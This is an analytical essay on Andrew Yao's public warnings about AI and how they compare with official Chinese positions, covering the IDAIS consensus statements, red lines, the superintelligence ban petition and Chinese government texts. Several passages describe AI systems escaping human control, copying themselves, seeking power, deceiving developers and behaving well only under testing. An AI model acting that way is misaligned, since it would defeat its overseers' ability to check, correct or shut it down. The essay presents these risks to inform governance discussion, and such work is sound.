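# Andrew Yao's public warnings about AI and how far they go beyond China's official positions

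## Who is Andrew Yao, and what would make his warnings independent of the state?

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who won the 2000 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He is one of the most senior scientists in China to warn in public that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and threaten humanity. Since 2023 he has signed joint statements about these risks at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists that he helped to found.

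Yao works at a state university in China, where the Communist Party oversees both the universities and the press. His warnings could reflect his own judgement as a scientist, the government's thinking, or some of both. Foreign governments trying to judge how seriously Beijing takes the danger should read them differently in each case.

### From Princeton to Tsinghua

Yao made his name in the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can do and how many steps, messages or random numbers they need. The Association for Computing Machinery singled out his work on pseudorandom numbers, cryptography and communication complexity in *Princeton University's Andrew Chi Chih Yao Wins the ACM's 2000 A. M. Turing Award* (2001). Yao started the field of communication complexity, which Grainger College of Engineering's *Andrew Chi-chih Yao* describes as measuring the minimum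 interaction that two or more parties need to carry out a computation together. One example is how much two people who each hold a long file must send each other to be certain that the files match.

His cryptography bears more directly on his later warnings. In a 1982 paper, *Protocols for Secure Computations*, Yao showed how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without either revealing their wealth. In 1986 he extended the idea to any computation between two parties. *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, a profile by the Japanese foundation that awarded him the Kyoto Prize in 2021, describes the problem as cooperative computation that preserves privacy. He and Danny Dolev also published a method in 1983 for testing whether security protocols hold up against an attacker who can read, block and forge any message on the network.

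People trained in this tradition expect a proof before they call a system safe, and nobody has such a proof for modern AI. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2025, Yao argued that safety matters all the more because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. He has real expertise on that point. His Turing Award for theory does not make him a good forecaster of whether machines will seize power, but he does know current systems at first hand. His recent papers include several on automated theorem proving and on the reasoning of large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

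Andrew Yao's official Tsinghua University CV, *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, lists a chair at Princeton from July 1986 to June 2004 and a move to Tsinghua that September. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific body, made him a foreign member in 2004. He gave up his American citizenship in 2015 and became a Chinese citizen, and in 2016 he became a full member of the academy, which foreigners cannot do. He has been dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences since January 2011 and of its College of AI since April 2024. His entry in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists him as dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

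Yao's influence extends well beyond his own research. TIME's *Andrew Yao*, a 2024 profile, credits him with setting up four AI institutes across China since 2018, and says his former students include the founders of the software company Megvii and the self-driving car company Pony.ai. This record makes him hard to dismiss as a crank or an outsider. But he has also spent two decades building institutions that need official support, which raises doubts about whether his warnings are his own or the state's.

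### What the warnings are about

Four terms recur in Yao's statements and in the Chinese documents one might set beside them. People use all four loosely.

Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future. A disaster that killed millions would not count as existential if civilisation later recovered. *AI's greatest risk*, an opinion piece in the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, treats "existential risks" as American vocabulary and the idea of AI safety as a "global public good" as Chinese. One columnist's impression is thin evidence of how officials choose their words, but it suggests that a Chinese document may discuss a threat to human survival without using the term "existential risk". Anyone who searches only for that term would then wrongly conclude that Beijing has not addressed the subject.

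Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This wording is close to that of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The petition calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. In the Yicai interview, Yao spoke instead of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means a machine with roughly the range of human abilities. AGI requires less capability than superintelligence, so a warning about AGI concerns something that may come sooner.

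Red lines are things that AI systems must never do or be used for. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched during the 2025 session of the United Nations General Assembly, distinguishes limits on how people use AI, such as a ban on handing it nuclear launch decisions, from limits on how AI systems behave, such as a ban on copying themselves without human approval. Yao signed the appeal, which calls for governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the list to later negotiation, so his signature shows that he wants binding limits but not which ones.

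Loss of control is the hardest of the four. In its basic sense, it means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This excludes everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving a wrong answer or an automated assistant botching a task. It also excludes a slower, "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on machines for so many decisions that they no longer really govern themselves. For active loss of control to occur, a system must be capable of undermining human control and have a tendency to do so, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and some think human extinction is among the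 possible outcomes.

Chinese writing has no such agreed threshold. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), written by the military lawyer Li Qiang, reports that Chinese literature contains no established definition of loss of control (失控, *shikong*) in the context of AI. CISS, the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, is separate from the bodies Yao runs. The project has a diplomatic background. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) explains that Chinese and American experts exchanged their own definitions of nine AI risk terms in Munich in February 2025, at an unofficial dialogue run with the Washington-based Brookings Institution, so that each side would know what the other meant.

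Li defines loss of control as a situation where an AI system fails to operate according to the objectives humans intended, or where humans can no longer oversee it effectively and intervene. Either condition is enough, so a delivery robot that takes a wrong turn would count even if it stops when its owner presses a button. Only the second condition comes near the scenario that worries Yao. Li also quotes the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a document from a Chinese government standards body, which describes a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control. But the glossary, again drawing on the framework, lists a different danger under the same heading, that extremists will use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case the state loses control of knowledge, though the AI may be working exactly as designed.

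The same Chinese phrase can thus refer to a malfunction, a takeover or a leak of dangerous know-how. Mueller and Snell (2026) find that the wider literature is also unclear, and that even writers who discuss loss of control at length tend not to first establish what control is. This ambiguity complicates any comparison between Yao and the government. An official sentence about preventing *shikong* matches a warning from Yao about machines escaping human control only if the surrounding text makes clear that officials mean the same event.

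### Which Chinese sources speak for the state

Foreign newspapers often report anything in the Chinese press as China's view. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) gives an example from after Donald Trump's first election, when a Guardian headline cited state media as saying that China should plan to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in the Global Times, a mass-market tabloid. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, owns the Global Times, but the tabloid is a commercial venture and its editorials do not represent its parent's views.

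The guide relies on a rule from Alice Miller, a former China analyst at the CIA, that a comment's authority depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. An editorial in the People's Daily ranks high because the paper represents the Party's Central Committee, while a professor's signed article ranks lower, even on the same page. Michael Swaine, a China specialist, used the rule in a 2012 paper on Chinese reactions to American policy in Asia. He sorted sources into those that explicitly speak for the regime, those that do so indirectly under pen names insiders recognise, and everything else.

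For AI, the same rule gives roughly this order, from most to least authoritative:

1. A speech by a top leader.
2. A document from a ministry, or a statement by its spokesperson.
3. A framework from a government standards body, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. It shows what officials were willing to publish and recommend, which is less than a law or a decision by the leadership.
4. An article in one of the Party's own journals, such as *Qiushi*.
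5. A scholar quoted in state media.

The first four count as official positions and the fifth does not. Some of the order is a judgement call, since Miller and Swaine were writing about foreign policy and had no reason to rank technical standards. Party journals are particularly hard to rank because an article's weight depends more on who wrote it than on where it appeared. Leaders' speeches belong at the top of the list wherever they are published. Unsigned editorials, by Miller's logic, should also rank well above a technical framework. Essays signed by individual academics may deserve little more weight than an interview.

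China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (March 2026) is an example of the bottom rank. It consists of excerpts from an interview with Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about the risks of AI agents. The headline resembles a government slogan, but the editors of the state-owned paper added a note that the views do not necessarily represent those of China Daily, let alone of the government. Yao's interview with Yicai, a Shanghai business news outlet, has the same standing.

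Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, told The China Project that even low-ranking sources show "the bounds of acceptable policy debate in China", and that if censors later delete an article, readers know its author went too far. By that reasoning, officials have at least tolerated a scholar's warning if it stays online. That doesn't show that they endorse the warning or that the scholar is independent of them.

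### Four tests of independence

A scientist can be called independent of the state in several senses, and four are worth testing separately because evidence for one can be worthless for another.

One test of independence is whether Yao says things that no official has said. This requires comparing his statements, in meaning as well as wording, with all official statements published by the same date. It also helps to compare dangers and remedies separately, because a government can accept that AI might escape control and still reject a ban on building it. Joint statements are weaker evidence than interviews, because a person who signs a text drafted with twenty others accepts it but might not have chosen any sentence in it.

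Timing can help show whether Yao's warnings were independent of the state. If he raised a danger a year before any ministry did, he was plainly not repeating the ministry. But if he was only a few weeks ahead, he could have seen a draft of the government's next document, since senior academics in China, as elsewhere, advise on policy. Publication dates are also weak evidence of when officials began to hold a view in private.

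The test of authority is whether Yao speaks without instruction or approval. It is reasonable to apply it to any prominent Chinese expert with a foreign audience, because FPRI's *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011), testimony published by an American think tank, describes propaganda officials who can coordinate with the policy experts who often talk to foreign media and intellectuals. The testimony is old and concerns security policy, so it shows that such coordination is possible but not that it involves Yao. This is also the test that outsiders are least able to settle. Public honours and official roles can show that the state approves of a speaker, as with Xi Jinping's letter to Yao and Yao's place in the leadership of CnAISDA, the network that represents China in AI safety talks abroad. But an instruction would normally leave no public trace, so finding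 no evidence of one would not show that none was given.

Finally, criticism means saying that a specific Chinese policy is wrong. A Chinese scholar risks very little by saying that all governments are moving too slowly or that companies are racing recklessly, because the complaint applies to everyone. The red lines appeal does not clearly meet this test. Its examples of possible limits include a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, which sounds like a rebuke to Beijing when it comes from someone who works there. But the organisers say that their examples may not reflect every signatory's views, and that all 193 UNESCO member states, including China, have already adopted the principle.

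A warning can pass some of these tests and fail others, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that a hydrologist at a state university tells a newspaper in March that a large dam could fail in an earthquake. No official has said so before, and the water ministry says so only in June. The warning passes on content and timing. Now suppose that the ministry had asked for the interview to prepare the public for an evacuation plan, and that newspaper readers had no way of knowing this. The warning is just as true and just as early, but it fails on authority. It also fails on criticism, because the hydrologist never questioned the decision to build the dam.

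## What has Yao said and signed about the dangers of AI?

Almost every detailed proposal that bears Yao's name is a joint text that other people helped write. He has signed the statements of all five IDAIS meetings and a call for a ban on superintelligence, and he co-wrote a paper in *Science*. His own remarks at conferences and in interviews are shorter and do not always go as far as what he signed.

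### Ditchley Park, October 2023: existential risk

Yao convened the first dialogue with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. More than 20 scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October. According to Tsinghua AIR, the AI institute that Zhang founded at Yao's university, only some of them signed the joint statement. Yao was among those who chose to sign.

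The 19 signatories wrote that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They warned that terrorists might soon use AI to help develop weapons of mass destruction, that future systems might escape human control, and that even systems that did what their designers wanted could destabilise existing institutions.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the statement in English and Chinese. The Chinese version uses a direct equivalent of "existential risk", 生存性风险 (*shengcunxing fengxian*), but says that AI "will" (将) pose this risk, where the English says "may". This makes the Chinese version firmer, though by less than it seems, because a risk is already something that might not happen.

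The signatories wanted governments to register all models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Developers would have to undergo independent audits and share their risk assessments with the authorities. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

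Before deploying a system, developers would have to satisfy regulators that it would not cross the red lines. For the most advanced models, they would also have to do this during training. The Chinese version adds that developers do this to obtain the regulator's approval, which amounts to a licensing system.

Yao's own comment in the announcement was much milder. He stressed the need to "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI", which almost any official or company could have said. Russell, by contrast, said that developers who cannot show that their systems are safe cannot build or deploy them, "Full stop." At this first meeting, only Yao's signature ties him to the claim about existential risk.

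### Beijing and Venice, 2024: red lines and proof of safety

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories wrote that unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". They compared the coordination they wanted with the scientific and diplomatic contacts that helped to avert nuclear war. Their list of red lines, which they called non-exhaustive, had five entries:

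1. An AI system must not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts. A system with copies elsewhere could survive the kind of shutdown that the Ditchley signatories had in mind.
2. It must not take actions that "unduly" increase its power and influence. The signatories did not define that word, which makes this line the hardest to test.
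3. It must not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. A perfectly obedient system could cross this line if its user were a terrorist.
4. It must not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This limits what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it.
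5. It must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. Inspectors who cannot rule this out cannot trust their checks on the rest.

To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed making access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's AI rules. They again put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Under this wording, thorough testing would be enough without a mathematical proof.

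Two months later, in May 2024, *Science* published *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*. Yao is the third of its 25 authors, after Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The authors warned that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. An early version came out in October 2023, the month of the Ditchley meeting, and similarly called for a third of research budgets to go to safety. Co-authorship is a stronger commitment than signing an open letter, because scientific journals expect authors to answer for what they publish.

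By its third meeting, in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, the group no longer thought testing was enough. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says that tests give only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model" and cannot guarantee that an advanced system is safe. It calls for developers to give their national authorities a "safety case" for models above certain warning thresholds, meaning a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and monitoring would continue after release.

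The title of the Venice statement repeats the phrase "public good" from Ditchley. A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not contribute to it, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. The signatories therefore proposed emergency agreements under an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities. Countries would register models, report incidents, and agree in advance on contingency plans and on "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

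They also called for research into how states could check developers' claims, and eventually each other's, without exposing secrets. Possible methods included audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. This part of the IDAIS texts is closest to Yao's own mathematics, particularly his work on the millionaires' problem, but it is not known whether he suggested it.

Some of the language had softened by the time of the Venice statement, which refers to "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" and does not use the word "existential". The demand for a third of research budgets became a request for "a significant fraction" of global spending. But the proposed institutions were more ambitious than anything in the Ditchley text. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of all three statements.

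### Shanghai and the superintelligence call, 2025

The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025 in Shanghai, just before that year's WAIC. Yao and the other signatories wrote that some AI systems already demonstrate "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive also signed the statement, points out in its newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) that the earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future.

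The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives capability, propensity and opportunity as the three conditions for active loss of control. A model that deceives its developers in a laboratory test meets the first two to some degree, but it may still lack the opportunity. The Shanghai claim is therefore compatible with thinking that today's systems can still be contained.

The signatories demanded that developers provide safety assurance through rigorous evaluations before release and monitoring before and after it. They also called on countries to commit to verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, and on governments and researchers to invest in systems that are safe by design, so that safety does not depend on restrictions added at the end.

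The Chinese news site Huanqiu described the change of emphasis since Beijing in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (古, 2025). The report compares the Beijing red lines to 紧箍咒, the spell in the novel *Journey to the West* that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head whenever he misbehaves. According to the report, the Shanghai statement concentrates on alignment, meaning whether a system's goals match human values in the first place. Red lines work only if somebody notices when a system crosses them, and deception makes that less likely.

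On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, and it lists Yao as a signatory. The red lines appeal of the previous month had left the choice of limits to governments. The Statement on Superintelligence calls specifically for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

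Both conditions must hold, so a government could not lift the ban if scientists were satisfied but the public still objected. The ban also covers development, which makes it stricter than a ban on release. But nobody has specified how to measure either condition or who would decide whether they hold. Retellings can understate the call. Chang's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* described it as a pause until society reaches a shared understanding of the risks, but a society could understand the risks and still have no safe method.

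Yao was one of tens of thousands of people who signed the petition, and his signature doesn't show that he helped write it. But it is better evidence of what he accepts than his signature on the Venice statement. The petition's operative text is a single sentence that anyone who rejects a ban on superintelligence has no reason to sign, while someone can sign a longer document despite doubting parts of it.

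### London, April 2026: attacks first, loss of control later

At the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, the group turned to people who use AI to cause harm. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), from Tsinghua IIIS, the institute Yao heads, confirms that he signed the declaration. The signatories predicted that, on current trends, criminals and other non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Of the forecasts in the five statements, this one is the easiest to check because it has a deadline of April 2027.

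Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power grids, against cyberattacks and to build their own capacity to test what frontier systems can do. They wanted sufficiently dangerous models to be tested before release and delayed where necessary, with "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" setting the thresholds. Trusted defenders would get early access to repair weaknesses, and developers would verify who was using the most capable models.

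The statement's second concern was biological misuse. In two years, it said, AI systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on laboratory troubleshooting and the design of experimental protocols. The signatories proposed mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and tiers of oversight modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and which developers cannot recall once released, they recommended removing high-risk biological knowledge from the training data.

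Loss of control appears only near the end of the London text, among the "broader set of risks ahead". The signatories had not withdrawn their earlier warnings, and they presented the lack of preparation for cyberattacks as a lesson for that later danger. But someone who read only that text would think Yao was worried mainly about hackers and terrorists.

The official Chinese translation again differs from the English. The English ends with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the Chinese version gives the stakes as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Neither version explains where its figures come from, so they are best read as rhetoric.

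### Yao speaking for himself

At WAIC in July 2024, four months after signing the Beijing red lines, Yao discussed a more familiar problem, data security, which he said AI has made 100 times harder to manage (Sun, 2024, *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*). The number looks like a figure of speech. Yao said that AI amplifies the existing risks of the internet, and that dealing with them would take lawyers, economists and governments as well as scientists.

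In the same remarks, Yao moved from leaked or stolen data to a danger closer to the joint statements' concerns about human extinction. He said computing power is frightening because it lets machines solve problems that were previously out of reach. He also cited Alan Turing, the British mathematician the award is named after, for the idea that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power. The English wording in Sun's report is probably a loose paraphrase of Turing, but Yao emphasized unpredictability again a year later in the interview with Yicai Global.

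In that interview, published on 28 July 2025, Yao said that AGI was arriving faster than expected, and that several experts believe AI may then become smarter than humans and hard to control. He attributed this worry to others and did not say that he shares it, although he had signed the Shanghai statement only days before. The article paraphrases him throughout, so that attribution could also be the reporter's.

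He was also hopeful. He said nobody can predict how profoundly AI will change society, but people around the world can have better lives if safety governance works. He thought Shanghai could become one of the most important centres for that governance. Three months later he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence until there is a safe way to build it. The two positions are compatible, because the interview was about AGI rather than superintelligence and his optimism depended on safety governance working.

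### What follows from a missing guarantee

Yao's most distinctive argument in the interview is that AI lacks theoretical guarantees. With a traditional program that sorts a list of names, a computer scientist can prove, without testing every list, that it will put any list in order, and can calculate the maximum number of steps it will need.

No comparable assurance exists for a large language model. Its developers write the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well on its training data. No known theorem establishes how the resulting model will behave in every possible situation, so developers have to test it, which gives much weaker assurance.

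A simple calculation shows how much weaker. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave plausible, roughly 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the model could still fail about 3 times in 10,000. If people used it a billion times a day, that would mean up to 300,000 daily failures.

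Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a model can recognise a test and behaves well only while it is being watched, 10,000 clean results reveal little about what it will do afterwards. The Shanghai signatories' evidence of deception adds a lot to Yao's argument because, without the guarantee, developers depend on tests that deception makes unreliable.

The lack of a proof that AI is safe doesn't prove that it is dangerous. No theorem guarantees that a surgeon will operate safely either, and patients reasonably rely on training, track records and the fact that one surgeon can harm only so many people. Without a proof, the risk is unknown and may turn out to be tiny. In the interview, Yao gave a reason for caution but left the size of the danger open. A warning about human survival needs two more premises, that AI systems are capable of enormous harm and that people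 could not correct a failure in time. The joint statements include both.

A proof would not guarantee that an AI system is safe either. A cryptographic protocol can pass the test that Yao and Dolev developed and still fail its users if a thief steals a laptop with the secret keys on it, because their mathematical model covers only an attacker on the network. Similarly, a proof that an AI system will never deceive anyone would need a precise definition of deception, and the system might do harm that the definition missed.

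The argument better supports placing the burden of proof on developers. If nobody can bound the risk of a powerful system, it makes sense to ask the company that wants to build it for evidence of safety before the public is exposed. How much evidence to demand depends on the stakes. Ordinary testing and an off switch may be enough for a customer service chatbot, but the signatories of the October 2025 statement want scientific consensus before anyone builds superintelligence.

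## Did his statements go further than official Chinese positions at the time?

Yao's statements went further than official Chinese positions on some points. Chinese officials talked about keeping AI under human control three months before the Ditchley meeting, so Yao was not ahead of them on that point. He said that AI could threaten humanity's existence about three years before the closest official text appeared. No Chinese official is known to have endorsed the call for a ban on superintelligence that he signed in October 2025.

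### Officials spoke of control first

On 18 July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, presented his government's official position at a Security Council briefing on AI. He argued that regulation should keep the technology from "turning into a runaway wild horse" (Zhang 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He wanted countries to make sure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". He also said leading technology companies should avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

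Yao was not the first Chinese scientist to raise extinction either. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed the same session and said that AI might cause human extinction, in the short term as well as the long term. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American non-profit that works on AI risk, quotes the remark. Zhang thanked Zeng for his insights but did not mention extinction. His speech was probably written beforehand, so the omission may not have been a reply to Zeng.

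The Ditchley signatories added the claim about existential risk, along with a detailed scheme of registration, audits and licensing. On 20 October 2023, the last day of their meeting, China's foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it supported discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Governments rarely draft such documents in three days, so the ministry was very unlikely to have been responding to Yao and his colleagues.

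In November, China, the United States and other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This was the closest China came that year to calling AI an existential risk, though, like Yao, it agreed to a text negotiated with many others.

Official language did not get steadily stronger after that. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), from that July's WAIC, promises controllable AI and "human decision-making and supervision". Its safety section is mostly about personal data, hacking, disinformation and terrorists, and does not mention machines escaping control. Yao had signed the Beijing red lines four months earlier. Comparing him with the declaration alone would overstate how far ahead of his government he was,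 because Zhang had gone further than the declaration a year before.

### The standards committee describes a takeover

By far the most explicit official account of loss of control in those years came from technical specialists. In September 2024, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, which includes the risk that AI will acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". Two of these, self-copying and power-seeking, were also on the list of red lines that Yao had signed in March.

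The committee proposed little to address the danger. It listed the scenario under "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. Its technical remedies for that whole category were to screen training data and outputs for discrimination and to equip AI in key sectors with emergency controls, which would do little about a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

Another of the committee's proposals was closer to the Ditchley statement Yao had signed, which had called for the registration of highly capable models eleven months earlier. The committee wanted systems to be registered if their computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold, and it wanted those systems to have safety protection from design through to maintenance.

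Version 2.0 followed in 2025 and again described an AI competing with humanity for control. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the regulator's WeChat account, 网信中国. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of the danger as current, stating that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. It calls for vigilance about whether AI's speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control.

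Version 1.0 had four governance principles, and preventing loss of control was not among them. Version 3.0 includes it in a fifth. But the committee still calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). Someone who signed a call to ban superintelligence would presumably put preventing loss of control ahead of innovation, at least for the most powerful systems.

### Leaders, and then a Party journal

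Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. On 26 July, Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC by saying that humanity should remain in control of AI however the technology evolves. The conference released the Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day, and Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it. Yao and his colleagues had presented their Shanghai statement the evening before.

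The plan has little in common with the Shanghai statement. One of its 13 sections covers safety governance and proposes risk assessments, testing systems, emergency response and sharing information about threats. Another suggests that countries recognise each other's safety testing platforms. The plan sets no red lines, does not propose licensing developers and does not mention AI systems that deceive their developers, which was the Shanghai signatories' main worry.

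Xi Jinping himself spoke about loss of control at WAIC on 17 July 2026. He said AI was advancing at a staggering speed, so countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted laws, technical monitoring and early warning systems to keep AI under human control. After that speech, Yao's concern about control was clearly an official one too.

The conference's own conclusions were more cautious. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) asks leading companies to "advance R&D with prudence", add guardrails to their models and deploy frontier models safely. "Prudence" could mean slower development, but the statement also promotes AI across industry and households.

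Extinction first appeared in the official texts four months later. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), an article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that this might even "threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存). That is the phrase used, rather than "existential risk".

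The essay appeared on 16 November 2026, three years and one month after Ditchley. It is a weaker source than a speech by Xi, and the byline has no affiliation to show how senior the author is. The warning is one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries.

### Five claims compared

A comparison on proof of safety should include binding rules as well as declarations. Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. The rules took effect before Ditchley, but they deal largely with what a chatbot tells its users, not with the red lines the Ditchley signatories had in mind.

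Most of the table's dates for Yao mark when he signed a statement. One exception is a June 2025 remark, which MIRI takes from the South China Morning Post. Yao said that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough, and he called for attention to "existential risks". He had signed a statement making the same claim at Ditchley 20 months earlier.

| Claim | Yao | Nearest official text | Gap in late 2026 |
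|---|---|---|---|
| AI may escape human control | Signed October 2023 | Zhang, July 2023; Xi, July 2026 | None on the basic danger, and officials spoke first |
| This could threaten humanity's existence | Signed October 2023; in his own words June 2025 | Qing Yuan, November 2026 | Small in content, but no leader or ministry is known to have said it |
| Red lines should be internationally verified | Signed March 2024 (audits of national rules); "verifiable" red lines July 2025 | Qing Yuan, November 2026, who wants red lines but proposes no checks | Large |
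| Developers must prove safety to authorities before release | Signed October 2023 | Generative AI rules, August 2023; TC260, September 2024, on registration | Partial: assessments exist, but not proof that a system will stay under control |
| Superintelligence should be prohibited until stated conditions are met | Signed October 2025 | Zhang, July 2023, asking companies to avoid risky technologies | Almost complete |

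The entry on red lines leaves out a narrower agreement that Xi and President Joe Biden reached in November 2024, that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This is effectively a red line, but it limits what governments do with AI rather than how AI systems behave, and the two leaders announced no way to verify compliance.

### Would Beijing slow AI down?

Officials who supported a ban on superintelligence should have found it easy to accept a slowdown, which is a weaker demand. They had several chances to do so in 2026. One came on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow their work on the most advanced models, and the heads of several rival companies agreed.

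Reuters asked China's foreign ministry about this two days later. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in vicious competition would disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interests (Wu and Cao, 2026, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, Xinhua). Guo may have been responding to Amodei's view, which the reporter had also mentioned, that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security, although his reply sounds like a dismissal of the whole subject.

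Guo's next answer supports the milder reading. Bloomberg asked him to elaborate, and on 15 September he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control. His wording was close to Xi's in July. He added that a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone, and he pointed to the UN. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. The news site Guancha printed both replies in *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026).

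The ministry was just as careful about the word "superintelligence". After Xi met President Donald Trump that month, American officials used the word in place of "artificial intelligence" to describe the results. A ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American wording and that all sides could discuss the matter further, according to the Beijing News's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The ministry was still discussing the term and was some way from a policy of banning superintelligence.

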